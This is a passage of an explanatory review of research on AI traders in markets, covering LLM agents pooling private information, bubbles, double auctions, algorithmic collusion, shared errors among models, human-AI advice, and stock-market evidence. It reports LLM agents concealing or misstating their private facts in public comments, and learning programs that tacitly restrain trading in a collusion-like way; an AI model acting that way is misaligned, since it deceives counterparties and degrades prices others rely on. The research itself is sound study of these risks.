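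These results concern price efficiency, not price informativeness. Everyone received the news at the same moment, nobody held private information, and nobody could pay to find out more. The experiment therefore can't show whether fast traders discourage research. Part of the gain in efficiency also came from the programming, because the limit-order algorithm always had the expected value and always offered to sell at prices in the efficient range.

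### How a market scoring rule sets prices

To see whether AI traders can pool private information, Galanis gave three LLM agents different facts about the same question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. They took turns trading a contract that paid £1 if the answer was yes and nothing if it was no. They traded with a program that always buys and sells, and that sets its price by a *logarithmic market scoring rule*:

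price of Yes = exp(0.01 × Y) / (exp(0.01 × Y) + exp(0.01 × N))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold, and the constant 0.01 determines how much purchases move the price. When Y and N are equal, the price is 0.5, and buying 110 Yes shares raises it to 0.75. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ makes a profit of 100 × ln(p₁/p₀) if the answer is yes and 100 × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it is no. A trader who moves it from 0.5 to 0.75 gains £41 if the answer is yes and loses £69 if it is no.

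The rule rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe. Someone who thinks yes is 75% likely expects to make £13 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75. Moving it to 0.9 instead would reduce the expected profit to £4, because the loss if the answer is no grows to £161. A trader who cares only about the current round therefore moves the price to their honest belief. The program takes the other side of every trade, so agents don't need to find a trading partner.

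### Why a price can be hard to read

The contract in Galanis's markets depended on three facts, such as whether sales in each of countries A, B and C had passed a million. Each fact was equally likely to be yes or no. In the easy version, each agent knew one fact, the contract paid if at least two were yes, and all three were in fact yes. The first agent, seeing a yes, should set the price at 0.75. The second can infer that yes from the price, because a no would have produced 0.25. Since its own fact is also a yes, it then knows that the contract will pay.

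In the medium and hard versions, all three facts had to be yes for the contract to pay. In the medium version, the third agent saw a no, so it could answer without reading the price. In the hard version, every fact was a yes, and the third agent had to work out what the other two had seen.

In the very hard version, the first agent knew facts B and C, the second knew A and C, and the third knew A and B. The contract paid only if *exactly* two facts were yes. All three were yes, so the contract was worth nothing.

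The first agent sees that B and C are both yes. If A is also yes, the contract pays nothing, and if A is no, it pays £1, so the right price is 0.5. One yes and one no would also have led to 0.5, but two noes would have led to 0. The others can therefore infer from the price only that B and C are not both no. The second agent also sees two yeses and arrives at 0.5, so the price doesn't move.

The third agent can work out C from that lack of movement. If the second agent had seen that C was no, it would have known that B was yes, because they couldn't both be no. It could then have calculated the contract's exact value and moved the price to 0 or 1. It didn't move the price, so C must be yes. The third agent already knows that A and B are yes, so it should conclude that all three are and push the price to 0. To do this, it has to reconstruct what the second agent would have inferred from the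 first agent's price if C had been no. It also has to trust that the second agent did that reasoning, because a confused agent might also have left the price at 0.5.

### What the AI traders' prices revealed

An existing theorem implies that fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four versions. In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The median final price implied a probability for the correct answer of almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5 in the very hard one. Three of the eight possible combinations contain exactly two yeses, so someone who ignored the very hard market and just counted combinations would have put the chance of a payout at 0.375, closer to the truth than the median price.

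Every market within a version had the same correct answer, which makes success on any one version hard to interpret. Prices in teams of the weakest models ended near 0.75 in both the hard version, where the contract paid £1, and the very hard version, where it paid nothing. On the hard version alone, these teams would look better than the strongest of these January teams, whose prices stayed near 0.5. But their prices carried no information about the correct answer, because they ended near the same value in both versions.

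Neither more rounds of trading nor public comments noticeably helped, although three honest comments would have been enough to solve any version. The agents wrote private notes averaging 84 words and public comments averaging 40, and often kept their facts out of the comments. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the first markets had shown. Prices were no more accurate, and the agents concealed or misstated their facts more often.

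In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares how often the final price came within 0.1 of the contract's true value in these markets and in those of the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of model ability.

| Version | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
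| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models failed the very hard version about as often, but their markets ended near 0.5 more often and close to the wrong answer less often. Across all the January teams, 30% of very hard markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 38% ended near 0.5. In April the figures were 10% and 66%. For someone who acts on prices, a price near 0.5 is much better than a confident mistake, but it doesn't help them tell which answer is right.

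Galanis compares this with the limits of human reasoning. In most experiments, people manage no more than about two steps of the form "what does she think that I know?" In one study of simple games, 93% of people chose sensibly given their own payoffs, but only 44% behaved as if they had reasoned through three such levels, and 22% through four. The comparison is loose because no people traded in these four markets. The very hard version is also a disguised form of a famous logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The January models described the puzzle fairly accurately when asked separately, but they did not appear to make the connection in any of their trading notes.

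### Bubbles

Prices can also go wrong when every trader has the same information. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), 20 copies of one model traded a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, while cash earned 5% interest. The share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. The average price in 19 human markets had a mean squared error of 430 around that value, compared with less than 1 in markets made up of either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The researchers call the models "textbook-rational", but three of the six they tested produced small bubbles and a fourth traded well below 14.

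Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, dispute the idea that AI traders steady a market. Their six agents forecast a price instead of placing orders, and the average forecast set it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast a price of 60, the price is 60, which is also the value of the asset's dividends. But agents earn money for forecasting the price, not the value. If five of them keep forecasting 500, the price stays at about 409 even if the sixth keeps forecasting 60, and the sixth earns nothing for being right about the dividends.

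Of the 15 models tested, four produced a bubble in every run and another did so in 40% of runs. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six runs. Three models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, held the price at or very near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves. When the researchers combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs.

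Stronger models did not reliably reduce bubbles in such markets. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five agents that tended to produce bubbles, it stopped forecasting the correct value of 60 and began to predict what the others would do. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and the bubbles in its market took longer to build. A market can thus contain agents that can calculate the correct value and still produce a price that mostly reflects their guesses about one another.

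The two experiments disagree less than their summaries suggest, since one of Henning and colleagues' three mixed markets also produced a bubble. Their markets could look calmer because the experiments used different models, or because a guaranteed buy-back gave the price an anchor that the forecasting task lacked. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents used a narrower range of forecasting strategies than people, and Henning and colleagues found the same for trading strategies. Agents that trade alike are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

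### Haggling over a price

In many markets, the private information is what each trader is willing to pay or accept. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, used 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers to repeat a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Each trader was given only its own price limit, between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply and demand balanced at $2.00 and six trades per round. They traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their offers until a bid and an offer meet.

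Smith's human traders got close to $2.00 within five rounds. By the fifth, their prices varied around it by 3.5%, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 agents completed only two to four trades per round on average. They mostly improved their offers one cent at a time, and many rounds reached the limit of 300 turns before willing buyers and sellers had met. Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, had prices that converged steadily like the human traders' prices. The exact gap between humans and models is uncertain because the human figures come from a single sequence of five rounds.

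GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also in Galanis's April teams, which solved the medium version every time. Those teams traded through a scoring rule, so they did not have to bargain over prices. Whether a model's trades produce an informative price therefore depends on the market's rules as well as the model. In Galanis's January markets, teams with higher scores on the general index of ability priced the contract better on average, mainly because they made fewer confident mistakes. In the double auction, the smallest model did best, though three models are too few to show that size was the reason.

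### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Other simulations use simpler programs that start with no knowledge of markets and learn by trial and error. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies several such programs, each with private information about an asset's value. They trade in a version of a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed orders arrive mixed with random ones and the price responds to the total. A large informed order moves the price towards the true value, which makes the information less profitable. Informed traders would therefore earn more if they all placed smaller orders, but competition normally prevents this.

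In the simplest version of Kyle's model, n informed traders all know an asset's value and compete for one round, and the price reveals n/(n + 1) of the variance in that value. With five traders, that is 83%. If the same five held back and together traded like a single monopolist, the price would reveal only 50%, even though they knew just as much. Dou and colleagues' market is more complicated, so these percentages illustrate only the direction of the effect.

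Their programs learned to hold back in two ways, without communicating or being told to cooperate. When there was little random trading, the programs could treat an unusual price as a sign that a rival had traded too aggressively, and respond by trading aggressively themselves. The threat of that response kept all of them restrained. In other conditions, the restraint came from faulty learning. A program that lost money on a large trade through bad luck tended to avoid large trades afterward and never learn that they were profitable on average. An earlier version of the paper attributes the reduction in price informativeness to both "artificial intelligence and stupidity".

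Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was none. Whether there was an agreement matters for deciding if anyone has broken the law, but the reason traders held back their information makes no difference to someone trying to learn from the price. Learning programs can also add noise to prices as they experiment. In the simulations of *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), each program's experiments added noise to the prices from which the others were learning, and markets with many such programs were less efficient than they would have been with fully informed rational traders.

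### People and AI agents in the same market

Almost all the experiments with language models exclude human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), for instance, covers 14 models in markets of 20 or 24 traders, all of them AI agents. Corgnet and colleagues had people and programs trade together, but the programs followed a few fixed rules and had nothing to infer from anyone's trades.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a design that comes closer. People and trained bots trade on whether published findings in economics, sociology and psychology would hold up if someone repeated the study. The market uses the same scoring rule as Galanis's. It has human-only, bot-only and mixed versions, so researchers can compare how well each version's prices predict the outcome. However, the participants joined in early 2023, and the bots were specialised programs,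 not today's general-purpose agents. The bots also trade before the people in each cycle, so the people may be reacting to a price the bots have just moved.

The newest models in any of these markets date from spring 2026, and stronger ones might pass the very hard version. None of the experiments gives people and LLM agents different private facts about the same asset. In a market that did, a person who saw the price stay at 0.5 would have to judge whether the last agent had worked through the alternatives or had not known what to do. Two thirds of the April teams' very hard markets ended near 0.5, although correct reasoning would have taken the price to 0.

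## Tests of shared error among AI models and among people they advise

Researchers can measure how often an AI model's mistakes coincide with those of other models and of people by giving them all the same questions with known answers. They have tested models working alone and people deciding with a model's advice.

### Nine models on the same questions

Kohli tested nine models on a reading task and found that together they were worth only 2.2 independent judges. In the main version of the task, a judge reads two sentences, such as "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and "A man is performing at a concert", and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct. The models came from seven families and included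 GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the main dataset, the majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli then simulated a panel in which each model made its typical mistakes independently of the others. That panel was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for some items being harder for everyone, with difficulty measured by human disagreement, but this explained only about 7% of the gap.

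All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. When the nine agreed on an answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

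Some of these errors were closer to minority opinions. On the 51 items that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel, and on 22 of those items no label had the support of half the people.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the main dataset, and to 4.8 and 4.0 on the other two. The data include how many people chose each label but not who chose it, so Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the totals. The model panel had only nine judges. With nine people, the estimate for the main dataset would be about 5.5.

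A bigger problem is that this "panel" consists of different strangers for each item. A real panel would judge all 1,000 items together, and some of its members might share habits that don't show in the totals. The 100 people who judged each item also defined its correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made counts as correct. This excludes the shared human errors that would most damage a majority vote. People may well err more independently than these models, but the twofold advantage comes partly from how Kohli defined and sampled human error.

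### Stronger models share more of their errors

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers to 400 prompts. They were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three together as informative as 1.4 independent judges.

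Adding weaker models to a panel can restore some independence. Six leading models, including these three, were worth 1.9 independent judges. Adding five small open models, which were right only about 66% of the time, doubled the figure to 3.8, because the strong and weak models' errors correlated at only 0.07. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone were more accurate than this more independent panel, at 93.3%.

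*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs also shared errors with specialised decision models that scored the same work, and that these errors persisted in each vendor's higher-tier models. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters whose scores counted as correct, but the data could not separate these causes.

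### Do forecasting models share a bias?

Forecasting is a firmer test than reading, because events show which answers were right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise". At that correlation, the three together would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

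That conclusion is stronger than the number allows, because the same outcome enters every forecaster's error. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people pick a random probability between 0 and 100% for each question. Their picks have a variance of 1/12 and nothing in common. But both errors also contain the outcome, which has a variance of 1/4, so the errors correlate at

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

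This is almost the figure Spiro found for the three models. Averaging the two people's picks would improve accuracy only slightly, as the high correlation implies, but their errors are correlated because neither person knows what will happen, not because they share a bias. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but takes that range from earlier research. The fair comparison would be with individual Metaculus forecasters' errors on the same questions, calculated the same way. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common tendency than the correlation is.

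Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoided the problem by comparing models' forecasts directly with one another. They gave five models search results for 113 Metaculus questions and looked for the best way to combine five forecasts. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy alone, but removing it from the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Because the study used so few questions and gave no margins of error, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, but the results suggest that the models do not all make the same errors.

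Models may also have learned the outcomes during training. Spiro's questions closed between 2019 and 2025, and Spiro flagged 27% of them as probably leaked because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without these questions, the correlation was 0.78. However, this filter removes only questions that all three models got right, and it misses those whose outcome only one model had learned.

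Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, sorted questions by date instead. He asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the initial set of 208, the average forecast of ten commercial models seemed far better than that of five small ones, whose squared error was 36% higher. On questions that closed after every model's training had ended, the difference shrank to 9%. The 15-model average had a squared error of 0.313 on these questions, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. The models could not search the web, which probably explains part of this result. But a model's score on old questions can clearly reflect outcomes it learned in training rather than skill at forecasting.

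### Did the Metaculus crowd move towards the models?

If people consult models before forecasting, the models' errors could spread to the crowd. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd did tend to move towards the models' forecasts, but both could simply have been moving towards the truth as news came in. Spiro therefore estimated the two influences together:

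change in crowd forecast = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + b₂ × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

The coefficient b₂ measures movement towards the models beyond any movement towards the outcome. Spiro's estimate was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the crowd's forecast had been 30% and the models' 70%, the estimate would imply that the crowd moved 0.9 percentage points towards the models, with a confidence interval from about one point away from them to about three points towards them.

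*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. If the true effect were 0.023, a study this size would detect it only 23% of the time. The effect would have to be 0.063, nearly three times as large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of 0.023, but his standard error implies roughly 1,300.

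More questions from the same months would not settle whether AI models influenced the forecasters. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the three models that Spiro used to measure influence existed. The forecasters could not have copied those models, though they might have copied an older one with similar errors. Metaculus also attracts practised forecasters, whose combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to a model. Because the site reports a median weighted towards recent forecasts, a few copied answers might barely change it. The test gives no evidence of a large early shift on Metaculus and very little evidence about less expert crowds or people who use today's models.

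Spiro's third study looked for a "fingerprint", meaning a tendency to overestimate certain kinds of events. He calculated the average error of the models and of the crowd in five categories, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns of error correlated at 0.87. On technology, for instance, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. If people had then absorbed the models' biases, the correlation should have risen, but it fell to −0.28.

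Spiro infers that the models inherited biases people already had. But each correlation uses five data points, and the later human averages include only six health questions and eight technology questions. The change was not statistically significant. The shared outcomes are a problem here too, because if unusually few technology events happened, both people and models would seem to have overestimated how likely those events were.

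### Advice or an independent vote

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) measured the effect of advice by having 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an LLM assistant available. Those with a strong assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no specific forecasting advice. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen) helped. Advice can therefore improve individual judgments, but a model's answer might be more useful as a separate vote than as advice.

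Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two uses. In their alternative, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answers. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

If everyone's errors are independent, people are right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the method's accuracy is

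pa + p²(1 − a) + pa(1 − p)

The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the two people are right, and only the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the method is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They paired up the answers of people who had worked without AI and calculated what the method would have decided. The method was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though by only 0.2 points in one. People with AI advice did better than people without it, so both ways of using AI improved on people working without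 it.

The advantage came from the roughly one-third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it 34% of the time. Tiebreakers, who only judged the case, sided with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, however, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone. People with advice rejected a wrong AI answer that contradicted their own 80% of the time, while tiebreakers chose against it only 47% of the time. The method was still more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the method beat advice by 10.4 points. If those two gaps stayed the same, advice would become more accurate than the method once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. An AI system could easily be that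 unreliable on one kind of case, such as a rare tumour, while being accurate on average.

The tiebreakers' record also shows that people and AI systems share errors. Tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but 47% of the time when it was wrong. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the two rates would be equal.

A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the method with a majority vote of three people. In six datasets, the method was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The paper's calculations show that the method can beat both the AI alone and the human majority when the AI is about as accurate as people and makes different mistakes. It can't beat both when all the judges err on nearly the same cases.

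The method also needs competent tiebreakers. The AI explained its advice in 16 further comparisons. The method did better in 11 of them, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

### Advice that made errors less alike

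He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, found that people's errors can become less alike when they take advice from the same AI system. At a large teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans learned to diagnose lung cancer. Each then classified the same 30 scans as malignant or benign. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI assistance during a training workshop, during the diagnoses, during both or not at all. The AI marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

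To measure how much the trainees' errors overlapped, the researchers took majority votes from every possible committee of three within each group. They compared each committee's accuracy with the accuracy it would have had if its members' errors had been independent.

| AI assistance | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
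| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Assistance during diagnosis made trainees more accurate and cut the loss from shared errors by more than half. Assistance only in the workshop also made them more accurate, but their errors overlapped slightly more, perhaps because they had all learned from the same annotated examples. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not explain the smaller loss among trainees assisted during diagnosis.

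A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, suggests that the effect can continue after the AI help ends. Some trainees had AI help on the first 15 scans but not on the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had help, and their committees' shortfall was 2.6 points rather than 5.2.

### Reconciling the two results

He and colleagues compared people who had advice with people who had no AI, and Berger and colleagues also found that advice was better than no advice. The hospital experiment did not include a method that kept human and AI judgments separate, but the formula for the tiebreaker method gives a rough idea of how one would have performed. With trainees who are right 67.8% of the time and an AI that is right 83.3% of the time, it predicts 82% accuracy if errors are independent. A committee of three trainees with advice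 during diagnosis was about as accurate, but the tiebreaker method needs an average of only 1.4 trainees per scan. Shared errors would probably lower the 82%. Neither arrangement would have beaten the AI alone, though the committees with help in both phases did.

Advice can also reduce shared errors when people start with many of them and the adviser makes different ones. The trainees had learned from the same one-hour lecture and workshop, and many probably misread the same scans for the same reasons. The AI was trained on more than 40,000 patient cases with diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples, so it could correct some of these misreadings. A chatbot trained on human writing may share its users' misconceptions, as Spiro suspects, and its advice would then reinforce them. The hospital result may therefore not apply to general advice from chatbots.

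How readily people copy wrong advice also matters. On the five scans the AI got wrong, trainees who had its help during diagnosis disagreed with its classification about two thirds of the time, so most of their answers were right. If they had followed it two thirds of the time instead, most committees would have been wrong on a typical scan of this kind. The trainees had good reason to check the AI's answers, because they could still see the scan, the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and the top 3% won a cash prize. A crowdworker who earns a fixed fee per label has less reason to check.

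Both experiments also involved small groups. The average shortfall of three-person committees doesn't show how many scans the majority of a large crowd would get wrong.

### Diversity among scholars and models

People's individual answers can be worse than those of AI models and still combine better. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 73 social scientists and doctoral scholars with 25 language models. Both groups predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, would be linked to whether it discussed racial or gender inequality, and wrote theories to explain the links. The researchers scored the predictions against a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

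On single features linked to discussion of race, the average person scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416. Combining everyone's predictions raised the human score to 0.584 but the models' score only to 0.475. The human advantage remained in crowds of equal size, so it did not come from having more people. Across the four prediction tasks, human predictions were on average 86% more diverse by the researchers' measures. Human theories also varied more. In a numerical representation of meaning, they were about 2.4 times as far from their group's average as the models' theories were.

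But the human crowd was significantly better on only one of the four tasks. On pairs of features linked to discussion of race, combining answers helped people more, raising their score from 0.128 to 0.348, but the models started at 0.400 and reached 0.528. The difference between the two crowds' combined scores was not statistically significant. Diversity raises the value of combining answers, but it may not make up for a large difference in individual accuracy.

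Since the models are often more accurate individually and people are more varied, a mixed crowd might do better than a crowd of either alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which this happened, with groups of 2 to 16 members. A mixed crowd can still miss what both people and models overlook. In a study by Li and colleagues, the estimated share of Asian authors was among the strongest predictors of whether a paper discussed gender inequality, but only 6 of the 98 human and AI participants picked it.

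## Field evidence from stock markets and prediction markets

Stock exchanges have the longest record of people and machines contributing to the same signal. Economists have studied since the early 2000s how trading programs affect share prices. The true value of a share isn't known, so they judge its price by what happened afterwards. Prediction markets, where people bet on elections, company results and other events, have a shorter record, but the outcome of each event eventually becomes known.

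### Cheaper trading and faster prices

Until 2003, staff at the New York Stock Exchange updated the displayed prices by hand. The exchange then automated the job, which allowed trading programs to react much faster. It started with a few stocks and added the rest over several months. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this staggered change to measure the effect of algorithmic trading, and found that it narrowed the *bid–ask spread*, the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept, especially for large companies. If the spread falls from four cents to two, an investor who buys 10,000 shares and later sells them saves $200.

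Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied the fastest trading programs, which often hold a share for only seconds or minutes. They separated lasting price changes from temporary ones. A pension fund that needs cash, for example, might push a share from $20.00 to $19.95 by selling, although nothing about the company has changed. If the price soon returns to $20.00, the drop was a temporary error. High-frequency traders tended to trade against such errors and in the same direction as lasting changes. Yan (2019), in *The Real Effects of Algorithmic Trading*, reviews this literature and concludes that most of it likewise finds that algorithms bring existing information into prices sooner.

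### How much the price reveals before an announcement

Those studies measure price efficiency. To find out whether investors still go looking for new information, Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used the scheduled dates on which companies report their earnings. His measure takes the total movement in a share's price over roughly the month before a report and the days around it, leaving out movements of the whole market, and works out how much of it came at the report itself:

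jump share = price change at the report / total price change before and at the report

Suppose good results raise a share price by 10%, 6% in the weeks before the report and 4% when it appears. The jump share is 40%, so 60% of the news was already in the price. If nobody had researched the company, the whole 10% would have come as a jump. Dividing the jump by the total price change makes large and small surprises comparable, although the ratio means little when the price barely moved.

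Weller calculated this for 54,879 stock-quarters (one company in one quarter). The trading records came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and did not show which orders came from programs. As Yan explains, Weller inferred algorithmic activity from its usual traces, such as very small trades and large numbers of orders and cancellations for each completed trade. When this activity was one standard deviation higher, prices before the report contained 9% to 13% less information. The 60% in the example would fall to between 52% and 55%.

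Less of the news was in the price beforehand, which suggests that investors did less research or hid their orders more carefully. Weller's measure can't separate these explanations, but either way an outsider can learn less from the price. If algorithms had only sped up the use of information that traders already held, the price should have reflected more of the news beforehand.

The correlation alone doesn't show that algorithms caused the fall, because they may trade more in certain kinds of companies. Weller needed something that increases algorithmic trading in a share without affecting how much anyone wants to research the company, and he chose the share's price in dollars. US exchanges quote most shares in whole cents. One cent is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, so much smaller percentage changes in value can lead a program to revise its quotes for the $100 share.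 A company can also split one $100 share into ten $10 shares without changing its business, so the price of a single share should have little to do with research once the comparison allows for things like company size. However, companies with expensive shares may differ in other ways, and the relative size of a cent also affects what people pay to trade.

An experiment by the SEC answers the first of these objections. In 2016, the agency randomly chose 1,200 small companies and raised the smallest permitted price step for their shares from one cent to five. *The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021) reports that Charles Lee and Edward Watts found automated trading fell by almost 11% more in these shares than in a control group. Searches for the companies' official filings rose, especially in the weeks before earnings reports, and prices in the 60 days before a report reflected more of its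 news. But the SEC randomised the price step rather than the use of algorithms, and a five-cent step changes trading costs for everyone. Lee also warns that the result may not apply to very large companies.

### Forecasting profits years ahead

Price steps play no part in the design of Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*. They studied 18 stock exchanges, of which 13 saw high-frequency trading begin at different times, mostly between 2003 and 2009. The other five had little or none, for reasons such as transaction taxes, high fees or a ban on buying and selling the same share within a day. For each exchange and year, the researchers measured how well share prices predicted companies' cash flows and investment one to five years later. In simplified form, they then estimated

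informativeness = exchange effect + year effect + b × (1 if high-frequency trading has begun, otherwise 0) + controls

The exchange effect removes lasting differences between exchanges, such as Frankfurt and Mumbai, and the year effect removes anything that affected every exchange at once. The coefficient b measures the remaining change in informativeness when high-frequency trading begins. Informativeness fell by at least half a standard deviation for cash flows two or more years ahead, and by about 0.71 standard deviations for those five years ahead. Mutual funds also moved their holdings closer to the market as a whole and traded less on their own views of companies, which is consistent with their doing less research.

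High-frequency traders could have chosen exchanges where prices were already becoming less informative. Gider and colleagues think this unlikely, because these traders rarely hold shares overnight and so gain little from a price that will take years to correct. The start dates of high-frequency trading are less certain, because the researchers inferred them from jumps in cancelled orders and falls in trade size, and the two methods give dates two years apart for London. The five comparison exchanges are all in Asia (Seoul, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Singapore), so the result depends partly on whether prices elsewhere would have developed as they did there without high-frequency trading.

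Managers tend to invest more when the stock market values their company highly relative to its assets, partly because they can learn from the price. Yan found that investment responded less to this valuation where algorithmic trading was heavier, and the result held when he used Weller's share-price method to address causation. The effect was larger for shares that were hard to trade and for companies that few analysts followed. Companies also performed worse in the one to two years after periods of heavy algorithmic trading.

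Managers should pay less attention to a share price that has become less informative, so a weaker response isn't necessarily a mistake. The loss is the information that the price no longer provides. Investment can also follow share prices for reasons other than managers learning from them, for instance because a high price makes it cheaper to raise money. Yan's evidence is therefore more persuasive alongside Weller's results than on its own.

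### How prices can be both faster and less informative

The favourable and unfavourable findings mostly concern different time scales. High-frequency traders correct errors that last for seconds, Weller's measure covers about a month, and Gider and colleagues look up to five years ahead. A price can reflect an earnings report within a second of its release even if it reflected less of the report's contents the day before. The theory of costly research predicts this gap between incorporating and acquiring information.

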